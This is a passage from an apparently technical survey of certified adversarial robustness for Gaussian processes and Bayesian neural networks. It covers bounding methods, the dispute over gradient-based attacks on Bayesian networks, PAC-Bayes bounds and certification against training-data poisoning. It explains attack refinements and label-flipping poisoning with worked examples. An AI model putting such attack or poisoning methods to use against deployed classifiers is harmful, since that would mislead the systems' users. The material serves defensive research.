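E is unknown too, and Dudley's entropy integral gives an upper limit for it. The method measures the distance between two inputs by ρ(x, x′), the standard deviation of f(x) − f(x′). Let C(z) be the number of balls of radius z, in this distance, needed to cover T. Then

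E ≤ 12 ∫ √(ln C(z)) dz, with z running from 0 to half the largest distance in T.

The argument starts with a finite set of inputs, where the expected maximum of n normal variables with standard deviation r is at most r√(2 ln n), which grows very slowly with n. A coarse grid on T has few points. Each finer grid has more points but adds only small corrections, because neighbouring inputs have similar function values. The integral adds up the contributions of all the grids.

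For a d-dimensional cube T with sides of length w, Cardelli and colleagues use the bound C(z) ≤ (1 + √d K w/z)^d, where ρ(x, x′) is always at most K times the Euclidean distance between x and x′.

The resulting limit is valid but very loose. Over the whole range of integration, the bound on C(z) is at least 3^d, so the limit on E is at least 6.3√d times the largest distance ρ in T. In the numerical example, that distance is at least 0.1, the largest standard deviation of h, so the limit is at least 0.63 even when d = 1. Because this exceeds u = 0.5, the theorem would give no bound, and the value E = 0.1 would have to be derived another way.

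The formula's upper bound on E can be far above the true value. For a GP with one input, the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) and no training data nearby, the bound is about 1.1 on an interval of width 0.1 centred on x*, but the true value is about 0.06. With 784 pixels, the bound is at least 176 times the largest standard deviation. The 2018 preprint calls its bounds tight, but the abstract of the version published in 2019 omits the word.

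The preprint's appendix also wrongly limits the largest distance in T to 2v. The distance is a standard deviation and v is a variance, so the limit should be 2√v. For v = 0.01, the appendix gives 0.02 instead of 0.2. If the program used this formula, the published bounds for small variances are too low.

Cardelli and colleagues compared their bounds with sampling on a regression problem with two inputs and 128 training points. They drew 10,000 functions from the posterior and evaluated each at 2,025 points around the test point. The bounds were closer to the sampled frequencies at a test point where the GP's variance was low than at one where it was high. Sampling on a grid tends to underestimate the probability of failure because it can miss failures between grid points. A fine enough grid is impossible when the problem has many inputs.

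### Enclosing the mean and the variance

Both b and v require the extreme values of the posterior mean and variance over T. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean is a weighted sum of kernels, one for each training input:

μ(x) = t_1 k(x, x_1) + … + t_N k(x, x_N), where t = G^(−1) y.

The method encloses each kernel between two simpler functions. The common squared-exponential kernel is e^(−q), where q is a scaled squared distance between x and x_i. This curve bends upwards, so a tangent lies below it and a chord lies above it. To bound the mean from below, the method uses the tangent for each positive t_i and the chord for each negative one. The sum is then a quadratic function with a separate term for each input variable, and its exact minimum is easy to find.

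Suppose there is one training input at 0 with t = 1, and T is [0, 1]. The mean is e^(−x²), whose minimum on T is 0.368. The tangent at q = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.303. Splitting T in half and using a new tangent on each half raises the bound to 0.335. This is branch and bound again, and further splits bring the bound as close to 0.368 as the user wants.

The variance falls as x becomes more strongly correlated with the training inputs. Finding an upper bound on the variance means solving a convex quadratic problem, which standard solvers handle well. Finding a lower bound is harder because the corresponding problem can have many local minima.

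For regression, the usual decision is the posterior mean, so decision robustness requires only the bounds on μ(x). *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patane, Blaas and colleagues, 2022) guarantees robustness in this sense. Its regression result avoids Dudley's integral, but it covers only the mean and does not bound the probability that a function drawn from the posterior is not robust.

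### Certain bounds for a classifier

A GP classifier passes the function's value through a curve σ that turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. For two classes, the averaged probability of class 1 is

π(x) = E[σ(f(x))], with f drawn from the posterior.

Class labels do not have normal noise, so the exact posterior formulas no longer apply, and practitioners replace the posterior with a normal approximation. Two common methods are the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the posterior's peak, and expectation propagation (EP), which matches the posterior's mean and variance more globally. As with a BNN, a guarantee for the classifier then applies to the approximate posterior, not the exact one.

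*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) computes the lowest and highest values of π(x) on T. If the lowest value is above one half, the decision for class 1 is robust on all of T. This bound on the averaged decision holds with certainty, but it does not estimate P_safe.

The calculation is simplest when σ is Φ, the cumulative normal curve. Then π(x) = Φ(μ(x)/√(1 + c(x, x))). Suppose the mean lies between 0.5 and 1.0 on T and the variance between 0.20 and 0.44. When the mean is positive, more variance moves the probability closer to one half. On T, π(x) is therefore at least Φ(0.5/√1.44) = 0.66 and at most Φ(1.0/√1.20) = 0.82, so the decision is robust. The actual minimum may be above 0.66, because no input in T need have both the lowest mean and the highest variance.

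Evaluating the classifier at any input in T gives an upper bound on the minimum. If an input has mean 0.6 and variance 0.3, its probability is 0.70, so the minimum lies between 0.66 and 0.70. The program keeps splitting the box with the smallest lower bound until the gap between the upper and lower bounds is within a chosen tolerance. It can discard any box whose lower bound is above a value already found elsewhere, since the minimum cannot be there. The bounds hold no matter when the program stops.

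For other curves σ, the program divides the range of possible function values into n intervals. On each interval, it multiplies the lowest value of σ by the smallest probability that the function's value falls there, and then adds up the products.

Blaas and colleagues prove that the gap can be made as small as the user likes in finitely many steps. The posterior mean and variance change gradually with x, so their ranges over a box shrink to zero as the box shrinks. The only other error comes from the intervals. If there are n intervals and σ rises by 1/n on each, this error is at most 1/n. For a tolerance of 0.02, 100 intervals keep it to at most 0.01, and small enough boxes keep the remaining error below 0.01.

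The exact search can also show where attacks fail. Blaas and colleagues compared it with a gradient attack designed for GP classifiers. On a synthetic problem, the attack failed at every radius although adversarial examples existed, because the gradient at the test input pointed away from the boundary between the classes. The attack also failed on two digit images, even when it could change the selected pixels over their whole range. It worked on a spam filter, where the classifier was almost linear near the test input.

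### Robustness and further training

Blaas and colleagues measured robustness at 50 test inputs from each of three data sets. Their score was the highest class probability on T minus the lowest, so a lower score means greater robustness. The table includes each approximate posterior's distance from the posterior computed by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which they treat as the standard.

| Data set | Examples | Inputs that could vary | Distance, Laplace | Distance, EP |
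|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,200 | 2 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 11 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| MNIST, threes and eights | 8,403 | One feature of a 14 × 14 image | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Classifiers trained with EP were about five times as robust as those trained with Laplace on the synthetic data and the digits. The difference was smallest on the spam data, where the two approximations are about equally accurate. This fits the idea that a more accurate posterior gives a more robust classifier, but two approximations on three data sets are weak evidence for a general rule.

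Robustness also improved as training increased from 10 to 40 to 100 rounds. Kwiatkowska contrasts this with deep networks, where researchers have observed a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and calls for more research. But training here means adjusting the kernel's settings to make the training labels more probable, whereas training a network means adjusting a very large number of weights.

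Like Problem 1 in the BNN experiments, the score measures only how much the probability changes, so a falling score does not show that more inputs keep their class.

### What the calculations cost

Inverting G takes time proportional to N³. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, G has 3.6 billion entries and fills 29 GB at eight bytes each. The inversion takes on the order of 2 × 10^14 operations.

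The robustness check adds further computation for every box. Bounding the mean takes time proportional to N, and bounding the variance from above requires solving a quadratic problem with about N + d variables. To bound it from below, Blaas and colleagues solve 2N + 1 linear problems of similar size, or 2,001 per box for 1,000 training examples.

The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs that vary. In tests on a laptop, Blaas and colleagues let between one and ten pixels of a digit change by up to a quarter of their range in either direction. With a tolerance of 0.025, the average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds, with most of the increase after the seventh pixel. When the pixels could change by only half as much, even ten took only a few seconds. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 had less effect on the time, and five pixels with the larger allowed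 change took under 2 seconds. With more than two classes, computation time also grows exponentially with the number of classes.

Sparse GPs summarise the training data with a smaller set of points, which makes inverting the kernel matrix much faster. But they approximate the posterior, so a regression guarantee loses the advantage of being based on an exact posterior.

*Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (2022) instead bounds, over the entire input domain at once, an attacker's ability to turn a confident classification into a confident error. Blaas and colleagues note that an earlier version covers only two classes and attacks that change a limited number of inputs, and that it uses the mean of f but not its variance. In 2025, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* still described guarantees against adversarial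 changes to a GP's inputs as relatively underexplored.

### Very wide neural networks

Results for GPs are also relevant to neural networks. Suppose a network's weights are independent draws from the same distribution, suitably scaled. Each output is then a sum of many small random contributions, one from each unit in the last hidden layer. By the central limit theorem, this sum approaches a normal distribution as the layers widen. The outputs at several inputs also become jointly normal, so the random network converges to a GP.

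The network's structure determines the kernel. For relu units without random offsets, let the correlation between the values at two inputs be cos β before a layer. After the layer it is

(sin β + (π − β) cos β)/π.

Two inputs with correlation 0 therefore have correlation 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two. In networks of this kind, the representations of different inputs become more alike as depth increases.

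Cardelli and colleagues used such kernels on MNIST, treating the class labels as numbers to keep the exact regression posterior. Accuracy ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000. For most of the analysis, they used 1,000 training images and the kernel of a network with two hidden layers. They examined 14 small features in three test images and changed the pixels of one feature at a time.

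When the largest pixel change rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the bound on the failure probability almost doubled for some features and barely changed for others. The features' robustness ranking also changed, sometimes including which feature was most robust. If the program contained the mistake in the appendix, these values are unreliable as guarantees.

Cardelli and colleagues also compared the highest variance near each test image with the variance at the image itself. A high ratio would help a system that rejects uncertain inputs, because it could then detect altered images by their higher variance. The ratio rose with the number of training images but fell quickly to a plateau as the number of layers grew. They suggest that rejecting uncertain inputs works less well for deeper networks. The rising correlations may be part of the reason, since the variance can differ little between neighbouring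 inputs when the kernel treats all inputs as similar.

For a finite BNN, these results are only approximate. Other researchers have since bounded the rate at which random networks approach a GP, but Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* that those bounds apply only to untrained networks, because training makes the weights depend on one another and gives them different distributions.

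Adams and colleagues compute an error bound for trained networks of finite width by comparing them with a mixture of GPs. At each layer, they replace the distribution of the units' values with a finite list of points. If the weights are normally distributed, passing these points through the next layer gives a mixture of normal distributions. They bound the error of each replacement and combine the bounds. A larger mixture can make the total error as small as the user wants, though the computation required rises with the network's depth.

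They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most 0.01, the outputs of the network and the mixture can be paired so that they differ by more than 0.1 with probability at most 0.01²/0.1² = 1%. A safety probability computed for the mixture therefore also applies to the network if we allow a margin of 0.1 in the output and an extra 1% of failure probability.

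However, this bound covers only a finite list of inputs chosen in advance. A guarantee for all of T would also need a limit on how much the network's random outputs can vary between those inputs. BNN-DP and the methods using boxes of weights avoid this step by bounding the finite network on T directly.

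## Does Bayesian training make a network robust, and what if the posterior is wrong?

The methods above measure or bound the robustness of an existing model. Some researchers have argued that Bayesian training by itself makes networks robust. The networks in a posterior have different weak points, which may cancel when a BNN averages their predictions.

### Why weak points might cancel

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The gradient measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, and the attack changes the image in the direction that raises it. If the gradient is zero, it gives the attack no direction to use.

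Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that this gradient averages to zero over the posterior under ideal conditions, where the training data are unlimited, the network is wide enough to fit them perfectly, and the prior does not favour one perfect fit over another. The argument is most interesting for data that lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Images of digits are plausibly like this, since almost all combinations of 784 pixel values look like noise.

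A perfectly fitted network has zero loss everywhere on the surface the data lie on, so its loss has no slope along that surface. An attack has to move the input off the surface, where no data constrain the network. For each network whose output rises in such a direction, there is another that fits the data equally well and whose output falls at the same rate. The posterior gives both networks the same weight, so their slopes cancel in the average.

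Suppose two equally likely networks classify by the sign of their output, and a is the input's signed distance from the surface. One outputs 1 + 20a and the other 1 − 20a. The first makes an error when a is below −0.05 and the second when a is above 0.05, so P_safe is 0 on a region of radius 0.1. The average output is 1 at every distance, so its sign never changes.

The 2020 argument proves that each network has an opposite partner. Cancellation also requires the posterior to give equal weight to all the networks of each kind, which is harder to prove. The same six researchers later described the first result as a conjecture and proved a version of it with Gaussian processes (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*). They assume that the surface is flat, meaning a linear subspace. The posterior mean is a weighted sum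 of kernels k(x, x_i). If the kernel has the form g(x·x_i), its slope in a direction v at right angles to the surface is

g′(x·x_i) (v·x_i) = 0,

because every training input x_i lies in the surface and is therefore perpendicular to v. The whole sum has zero slope off the surface, for any number of training examples. The proof extends to other common kernels and to infinitely wide BNNs with independent normal priors.

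The theorem is weaker than local robustness because it applies only to the slope at x, not to every point of T. For example, an averaged output of 1 − 200a² has zero slope at a = 0 but turns negative once a exceeds 0.071. The theorem also covers only the average. Bortolussi and colleagues note that the slopes of individual networks generally do not vanish, so P_safe can be low even when the averaged decision is robust.

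### The first experiments

Carbone and colleagues tested BNNs on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. A BNN made of 250 networks drawn by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 97% of 500 digits correctly after a 15-step gradient attack with ε = 0.1. But when they changed each pixel by ε in a random direction, accuracy fell to 85%. They took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished. The gradient attack's result also greatly overstated the BNN's robustness, because an attacker could make random changes too.

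In the later paper, Bortolussi and colleagues compared three ways of training the same network, again at ε = 0.1 on MNIST. The multi-step attack reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 33.4% for an ordinary network, from 97.4% to 50.8% for a variational BNN, and only from 91.4% to 86.4% for a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo BNN. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs was also much less effective on BNNs. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because an output that hardly changes for numerical reasons would weaken this attack too.

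A simpler experiment tested the theory more directly, using data that lay on a line in a plane so that the researchers could measure the slope off the line. For one BNN, widening the hidden layer from 16 to 512 units reduced the average slope from 0.056 to 0.013. The slope of an ordinary network also fell, from 0.43 to 0.12. These results fit the theorem, but two-dimensional data are much simpler than photographs. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a real BNN is to the ideal conditions.

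### Attacking the averaged prediction

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind these and other robustness claims and found errors that weakened the attacks.

One fault was to average the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Suppose three networks give the true class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01. With the usual logarithmic loss, averaging the gradients weights changes in each network's probability by one over that probability, so the third network counts 60 times as much as each of the others. The attack is then directed almost entirely at a network it has already fooled. The correct gradient gives equal weight to changes in all three probabilities.

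The code also applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities, and applying it again makes those probabilities more equal. If a network gives one of ten classes a probability of 1, the second softmax reduces it to 0.23 and raises the others from 0 to 0.085. Some scores were also so large that the computer rounded the gradient to zero.

After correcting these faults, Feng and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo BNN to 2.2% and that of the variational BNN to 0.07%. They list these figures beside the original 97.0% and 93.8%, but the original tests used ε = 0.1 and the new ones used ε = 0.3, so an unknown part of the drop is due to the larger radius.

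Their own experiments compare BNNs and ordinary networks at the same radius. The table shows accuracy before and after a 40-step attack. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was too slow for the larger CIFAR-10 networks.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion MNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% → 0.6% | 92.3% → 6.7% | – |
| Variational inference | 99.2% → 0.6% | 92.6% → 5.5% | 94.8% → 5.3% |
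| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% → 0.5% | 93.0% → 5.4% | 94.1% → 4.2% |
| Ordinary training | 99.3% → 1.1% | 92.3% → 8.0% | 93.5% → 4.7% |

At smaller radii, accuracy under attack depended heavily on the seed and training settings, but Feng and colleagues still found no marked advantage for BNNs.

They also tested whether a BNN can recognise an attack by its own uncertainty. Half the test images were adversarial, and the BNN could decline to answer when it was unsure. They averaged its accuracy over all rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Declining at random would score 50%. Their strongest attack first changes the prediction and then lowers the uncertainty. On MNIST, the three BNNs with approximations that need less computation scored between 18% and 27%, so they rejected mostly the ordinary images. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo BNN scored 60% on MNIST but only 41% on Fashion MNIST.

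### What remains in dispute

Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments offered in support of the infinite-limit analysis, but write that they do not contest the analysis itself. Their experimental evidence is stronger, because a successful attack proves that a BNN's decision is not robust, while an attack may fail only because it is a bad one.

Their tests do not establish how an accurate posterior would affect robustness. According to their appendix, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chain discarded 100 networks and kept the next 100, taking 20 steps of size 0.001 between one network and the next. With standard settings, a weight would move by only about 0.02 over those 20 steps. The chain may have explored only a small part of the posterior, and the sampled networks may together have behaved much like a single network. The tested network had only about 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues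 leave open how robust larger BNNs trained this way would be.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) cites the negative result as evidence that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness, though it describes the subject as "still under foundational debates". Its attacks can push a BNN's average prediction towards a chosen value or change its whole predictive distribution, including its uncertainty. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains BNNs on simulated attacks rather than relying on built-in protection, and uses the attack on predictions and uncertainty from *Attacking Bayes* as one of its tests.

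*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies very wide networks without a posterior. It proves that stopping training early gives the best achievable rate of error under attack, while the smoothest function that fits every training label exactly has an error under attack that grows without limit. Great width and a perfect fit are therefore not enough for robustness. This agrees with the experiment on the line, where a BNN that assumed less label noise had steeper slopes off the surface. At 512 units, the average slope was 0.048 with an assumed noise of 0.1 and 0.013 with 0.4.

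Certification avoids the problem of weak attacks. Wicker (2021), in the thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found larger certified radii for a variational BNN than for the same network with ordinary training. This is better evidence of an advantage than a failed attack is, but it comes from one comparison, and the training algorithm, rather than the averaging, may have caused the difference.

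### Training for certified robustness

A more dependable approach is to make robustness part of the training. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the likelihood of each training label y with

λ σ_y(f_w(x)) + (1 − λ) min σ_y(f_w(x′)), with the minimum over all x′ in T.

The first term rewards a correct answer at x, and the second rewards one at the worst point of T. Interval bound propagation gives a lower bound on the minimum. It works here because each training step uses a single draw of the weights.

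Suppose λ = 0.25 and one network gives the right class a probability of 0.95 at x and at least 0.40 throughout T. Its score is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.54. Another network gives 0.90 at x and at least 0.80 throughout T, for a score of 0.83. The second network scores higher under the new likelihood, although the first has the higher standard likelihood.

Training with the new likelihood greatly increased certified robustness. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, interval propagation could not certify any images for BNNs with standard training. Training on gradient attacks raised accuracy under attack to about 80%, but interval propagation still certified no images. With the new likelihood, the best BNN was certifiably correct on about 75% of the test images. The figure was 73% on Fashion MNIST at the same radius and 50% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255. The new training also made most of the BNNs more uncertain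 about images unlike their training data, which is desirable.

Feng and colleagues found the same coding faults in this paper's attacks. They report that, with the faults corrected, accuracy under attack for one Fashion MNIST network would be around 6% instead of 40%. The faults do not affect the certified figures, which do not depend on attacks. The certified figures apply to a fixed set of sampled networks whose predictions the system averages.

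The CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. In the 2026 verification competition, a single network with fixed weights reached 84% accuracy and 66% certified accuracy at twice the radius. That network benefited from five more years of progress, but the comparison gives no reason to choose a BNN for certified accuracy alone.

Another drawback is that the result is no longer an ordinary posterior. Wicker and colleagues call the new likelihood a well-defined probability, but its values for the different labels can add up to less than 1. If a network's probability for the first of two classes ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 within T, the minimums for the two classes are 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7. Feng and colleagues object more generally that changing the objective biases the approximation away from the true posterior. Users who want a robust classifier may accept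 this, but the resulting probabilities for the weights are not a reliable description of what the data support.

### How far a wrong posterior can change P_safe

Every guarantee for a BNN applies to the distribution that the checker uses. Let P be the exact posterior, Q the approximate one, and H the set of weights that make the network locally robust on T. P_safe is P(H) under the first and Q(H) under the second. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set. Since H is one such set,

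|P(H) − Q(H)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

For example, suppose the weights have only two possible settings. The exact posterior gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, while the approximation gives 0.9 and 0.1. The total variation distance is 0.23. If only the first setting is robust, P_safe is 0.67 under the exact posterior and 0.90 under the approximation, so the error is also 0.23, the largest the inequality allows.

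The same limit applies to the averaged probability of a class, because each network's contribution lies between 0 and 1. If a certificate proves that the true class has an average probability of at least 0.65 under Q, and the distance is at most 0.1, then the average under P is at least 0.55, so with two classes the decision is still robust.

Variational inference usually minimises a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average under Q of ln(Q(w)/P(w)). Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

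TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(Q‖P)/2).

If the divergence is 0.02, Pinsker's bound is √0.01 = 0.1, so a P_safe of 0.95 under the approximation would guarantee at least 0.85 under the exact posterior. At a divergence of 2 or more, the bound is at least 1 and therefore useless.

Unfortunately, nobody knows the divergence for a realistic network. It satisfies

KL(Q‖P) = ln p(D) − F(Q),

where F(Q) is the quantity that the optimiser maximises. The program can estimate F(Q), but p(D) is the integral in Bayes' rule that makes the exact posterior intractable. Users can see that the divergence is falling without knowing how much of it remains. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has a similar problem, since its convergence to the posterior does not tell users how far away a chain of practical length still is.

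The divergence is also likely to be far above 0.02, because small errors add up over the weights. If a BNN has 100,000 independent weights and the approximation gets each standard deviation wrong by 0.05%, the divergence is about 0.025. With errors of 1%, it is about 10.

Much of this divergence may be harmless. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output. A layer of 512 units has 512! equivalent orderings, and the exact posterior gives them all equal probability. An approximation that covers only one of them has a divergence of at least ln(512!), or about 2,700, even if it describes the network's behaviour perfectly. P_safe depends only on the functions the networks compute, so a bound on the distance between distributions over functions would be enough. That distance is never larger than the distance between the corresponding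 distributions over weights, but nobody can compute it for realistic networks either.

### When the prior or the model is wrong

Even an exact posterior can mislead if its assumptions are false. In the two-setting example, the first setting's posterior probability of 2/3 depends on giving both settings equal prior probability. With a prior of 0.1 for the first setting, the same data would give it a posterior probability of 0.18. If only that setting is robust, P_safe would fall from 0.67 to 0.18.

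Priors for real networks are usually chosen for convenience, for example independent normal distributions for all the weights. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which narrow priors made a BNN more robust but unable to fit the data, while wide priors had the opposite effect.

The likelihood can be wrong too. It may assume that labelling errors are independent when one careless annotator labelled a whole batch, or the network may be unable to represent the true relationship. More data will concentrate the posterior on the networks that fit best under the false assumptions without correcting those assumptions, so P_safe can approach 1 while all those networks give the same wrong answer.

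### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound is a limit on a model's error on new data that holds even if the prior is false. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The bound applies to any distribution Q over networks, whether or not it comes from Bayes' rule. A standard version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m independent training examples, every Q satisfies

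average error on new data ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖prior) + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)).

The averages are over networks drawn from Q. The prior must be fixed before seeing the data, but it need not be true. A poor prior only makes the divergence larger and the bound looser. This divergence is easy to compute for normal distributions, unlike the divergence from the exact posterior. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.065 for a divergence of 500 and 0.20 for a divergence of 5,000.

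Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, extended such bounds to perturbed inputs for binary classifiers. Each training example is paired with n random perturbations drawn from a distribution that can imitate an attack. They bound the probability that a weighted vote of the networks errs on one random perturbation, and the probability that it errs on at least one of the n. Because perturbations of the same example are not independent, they use a version of PAC-Bayes for dependent data.

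The vote's error rate is at most twice the networks' average error rate, because whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the voting weight is wrong too. An average error of at most 12% therefore guarantees only that the vote errs at most 24% of the time.

Viallard and colleagues prove that both of these error rates are at most the worst-case error rate, which is the probability that some adversarial example exists. An upper bound on either rate therefore does not bound the worst case. As with random-input robustness, random samples can easily miss a tiny unsafe region. Viallard and colleagues also prove that the worst-case rate exceeds the other two by at most the total variation distance between the randomly perturbed examples and the worst-case ones. For images this distance is probably close to 1, because random noise rarely resembles the worst perturbation.

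Later work addresses attacks more directly. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) bases its bounds on the spectral norms of a network's weight matrices, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* includes the attack in the loss and finds the distribution that minimises the resulting objective. Its bounds also allow for a test-time attacker stronger or weaker than the one assumed in training.

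A PAC-Bayes bound can also be combined with a deterministic verifier, because the standard inequality holds for any penalty between 0 and 1. The penalty here is 1 if the verifier cannot prove that a network is right on all of T around an example, and 0 otherwise. The inequality then gives a lower bound on the average P_safe over new inputs, under the distribution Q that the system uses. If the average penalty in training is 0.30 and the last term is 0.065, the average P_safe is at least 0.635. Estimating the training penalty from sampled networks adds a small error.

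This bound needs no assumption about the prior or the exact posterior, but new inputs must come from the same source as the training data. It also does not describe any particular input. An average of 0.635 could mean that P_safe is 0.635 everywhere, or that it is 1 for 63.5% of inputs and 0 for the rest.

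## Can a guarantee cover altered training data or a repeated training run?

Bayes' rule and PAC-Bayes bounds both use the training examples as given, but someone may have altered some of them. The same training program might also have produced a different network with another random seed.

Altering one training label can change a posterior considerably. In the earlier example, two equally likely settings of the weights gave the observed labels probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, so the first setting had a posterior probability of 2/3. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker flips a label that had probability 0.8 under the first setting and 0.5 under the second. The first likelihood falls to 0.02 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.005, the second stays at 0.01, and the first setting's posterior probability drops to 1/3. The calculation is correct for the altered labels, and nothing in it reveals the attack.

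Data poisoning means altering training data to make a model err. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that an attacker with 60 dollars could have poisoned several widely used data sets collected from the web.

A poisoning certificate is a proof that the model's answer to a particular input would stay the same after any change to at most k training examples. The user's data may already be poisoned when the certificate is computed. If the attacker changed at most k examples, the certificate also covers the clean data set, so a model trained on clean data would have given the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

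### Enclosing every possible training run

Testing every possible change to the training data is impractical. With 128 training examples and two classes, there are 265 million ways to flip exactly five labels, and each would need its own training run. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead track an interval for every weight throughout training. These intervals contain the weights of every run in which up to k examples are changed.

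Ordinary training repeats one small step. For each example in a batch, the program computes a gradient, which measures how fast the penalty on that example would rise if each weight increased. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights in the opposite direction, by an amount that the learning rate controls.

Suppose a model has one weight w and predicts w·x. The batch has four examples, all with x = 1, and their labels are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. With squared error, the gradient for an example with label y is 2(w − y). If w starts at 0, the average gradient is −2. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves w to 0.2.

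An attacker who changes one label by up to 0.5 changes one gradient by up to 1 and the average gradient by up to 0.25. The average then lies between −2.25 and −1.75, so w is in [0.175, 0.225] after the first step.

In the second step, the gradients depend on w as well as on the labels. The average of the unaltered gradients is 2w − 2, which lies between −1.65 and −1.55 on this interval. Allowing for the attacker widens the range to [−1.90, −1.30]. The method combines the lowest weight with the highest gradient, and the highest weight with the lowest gradient:

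new lower end = 0.175 + 0.1 × 1.30 = 0.305,

new upper end = 0.225 + 0.1 × 1.90 = 0.415.

An attacker can only reach weights between 0.315 and 0.405. The interval is wider than this range because it combines the lowest weight, 0.175, with the highest gradient, which belongs to a different weight, 0.225.

This small error grows with every step. If training continues on the same batch, the interval's width is multiplied by 1.2 at each step and then increases by 0.05, so it reaches 9.3 after 20 steps. The range of weights the attacker can reach never exceeds 0.25, because training pulls w towards the average label, and changing one label by 0.5 moves that average by only 0.125 in either direction.

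For a network, the method bounds each example's gradient by passing intervals forwards through the layers and then backwards. At each training step, it adds up, for each weight, the k changes that would raise the average gradient most. This also loosens the bound, because the worst k examples for one weight are rarely the worst for another, while a real attacker has to choose one set. The method also allows k changes in every batch, but a certificate for the whole data set covers only k changes in total, since all of them might fall in one batch.

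If the attacker can replace examples with anything, a single gradient could be arbitrarily large. A guarantee against this attacker therefore requires changing the training algorithm to clip every gradient to a fixed range.

The final result is a box of weights, like the boxes that Wicker and colleagues used for BNNs. Bound propagation through the box gives a range for each class's score at a test input. If one class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, no allowed change to the data can alter the predicted class for that input.

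### What the intervals can certify

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In the easiest, a network learned to predict household electricity use from 11 inputs in one pass through 2 million examples, in batches of 10,000. The bounds on the network's error were still informative even when every example could change slightly.

For MNIST, they first reduced each image to 32 numbers and allowed only the labels to change. Each batch was the whole training set of 60,000 images, and they made three passes, so training took three steps, compared with thousands in ordinary training. They acknowledge that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes than usual, and that the bounds are especially loose when there are more than two classes.

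The method is more practical for fine-tuning, where only the last layers of an existing network change. In one test, the last layer of a network was retrained to recognise an additional eye disease from retinal scans. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy as long as no more than about 600 of the 3,000 new images in each batch could have wrong labels. The guarantee was much weaker when the attacker could also alter the scans at test time. Changes of 0.009 per pixel brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50% even without any poisoning.

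The certified run took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as ordinary training on three of the tasks, and nearly ten times as long on the retinal scans.

Exact optimisation can make the bounds much tighter in very small problems. In *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), the same group trained a classifier with ten weights on 128 points for 14 steps and allowed one flipped label. The fast method took two seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 339.7. Treating the whole training run as one optimisation problem reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. Retraining with each of the 128 possible flips confirmed that no weight's interval could be narrower.

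Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the attacker's choices, every training step and the test predictions into a single optimisation problem instead of using a box of weights. Its solution is the worst possible attack, so the method does not overestimate the attack's effect. But all their models had a single linear layer. On 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only for five or fewer flipped labels, though it still gave valid bounds for more. The earlier methods certified nothing on any of these problems.

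### A vote among separately trained networks

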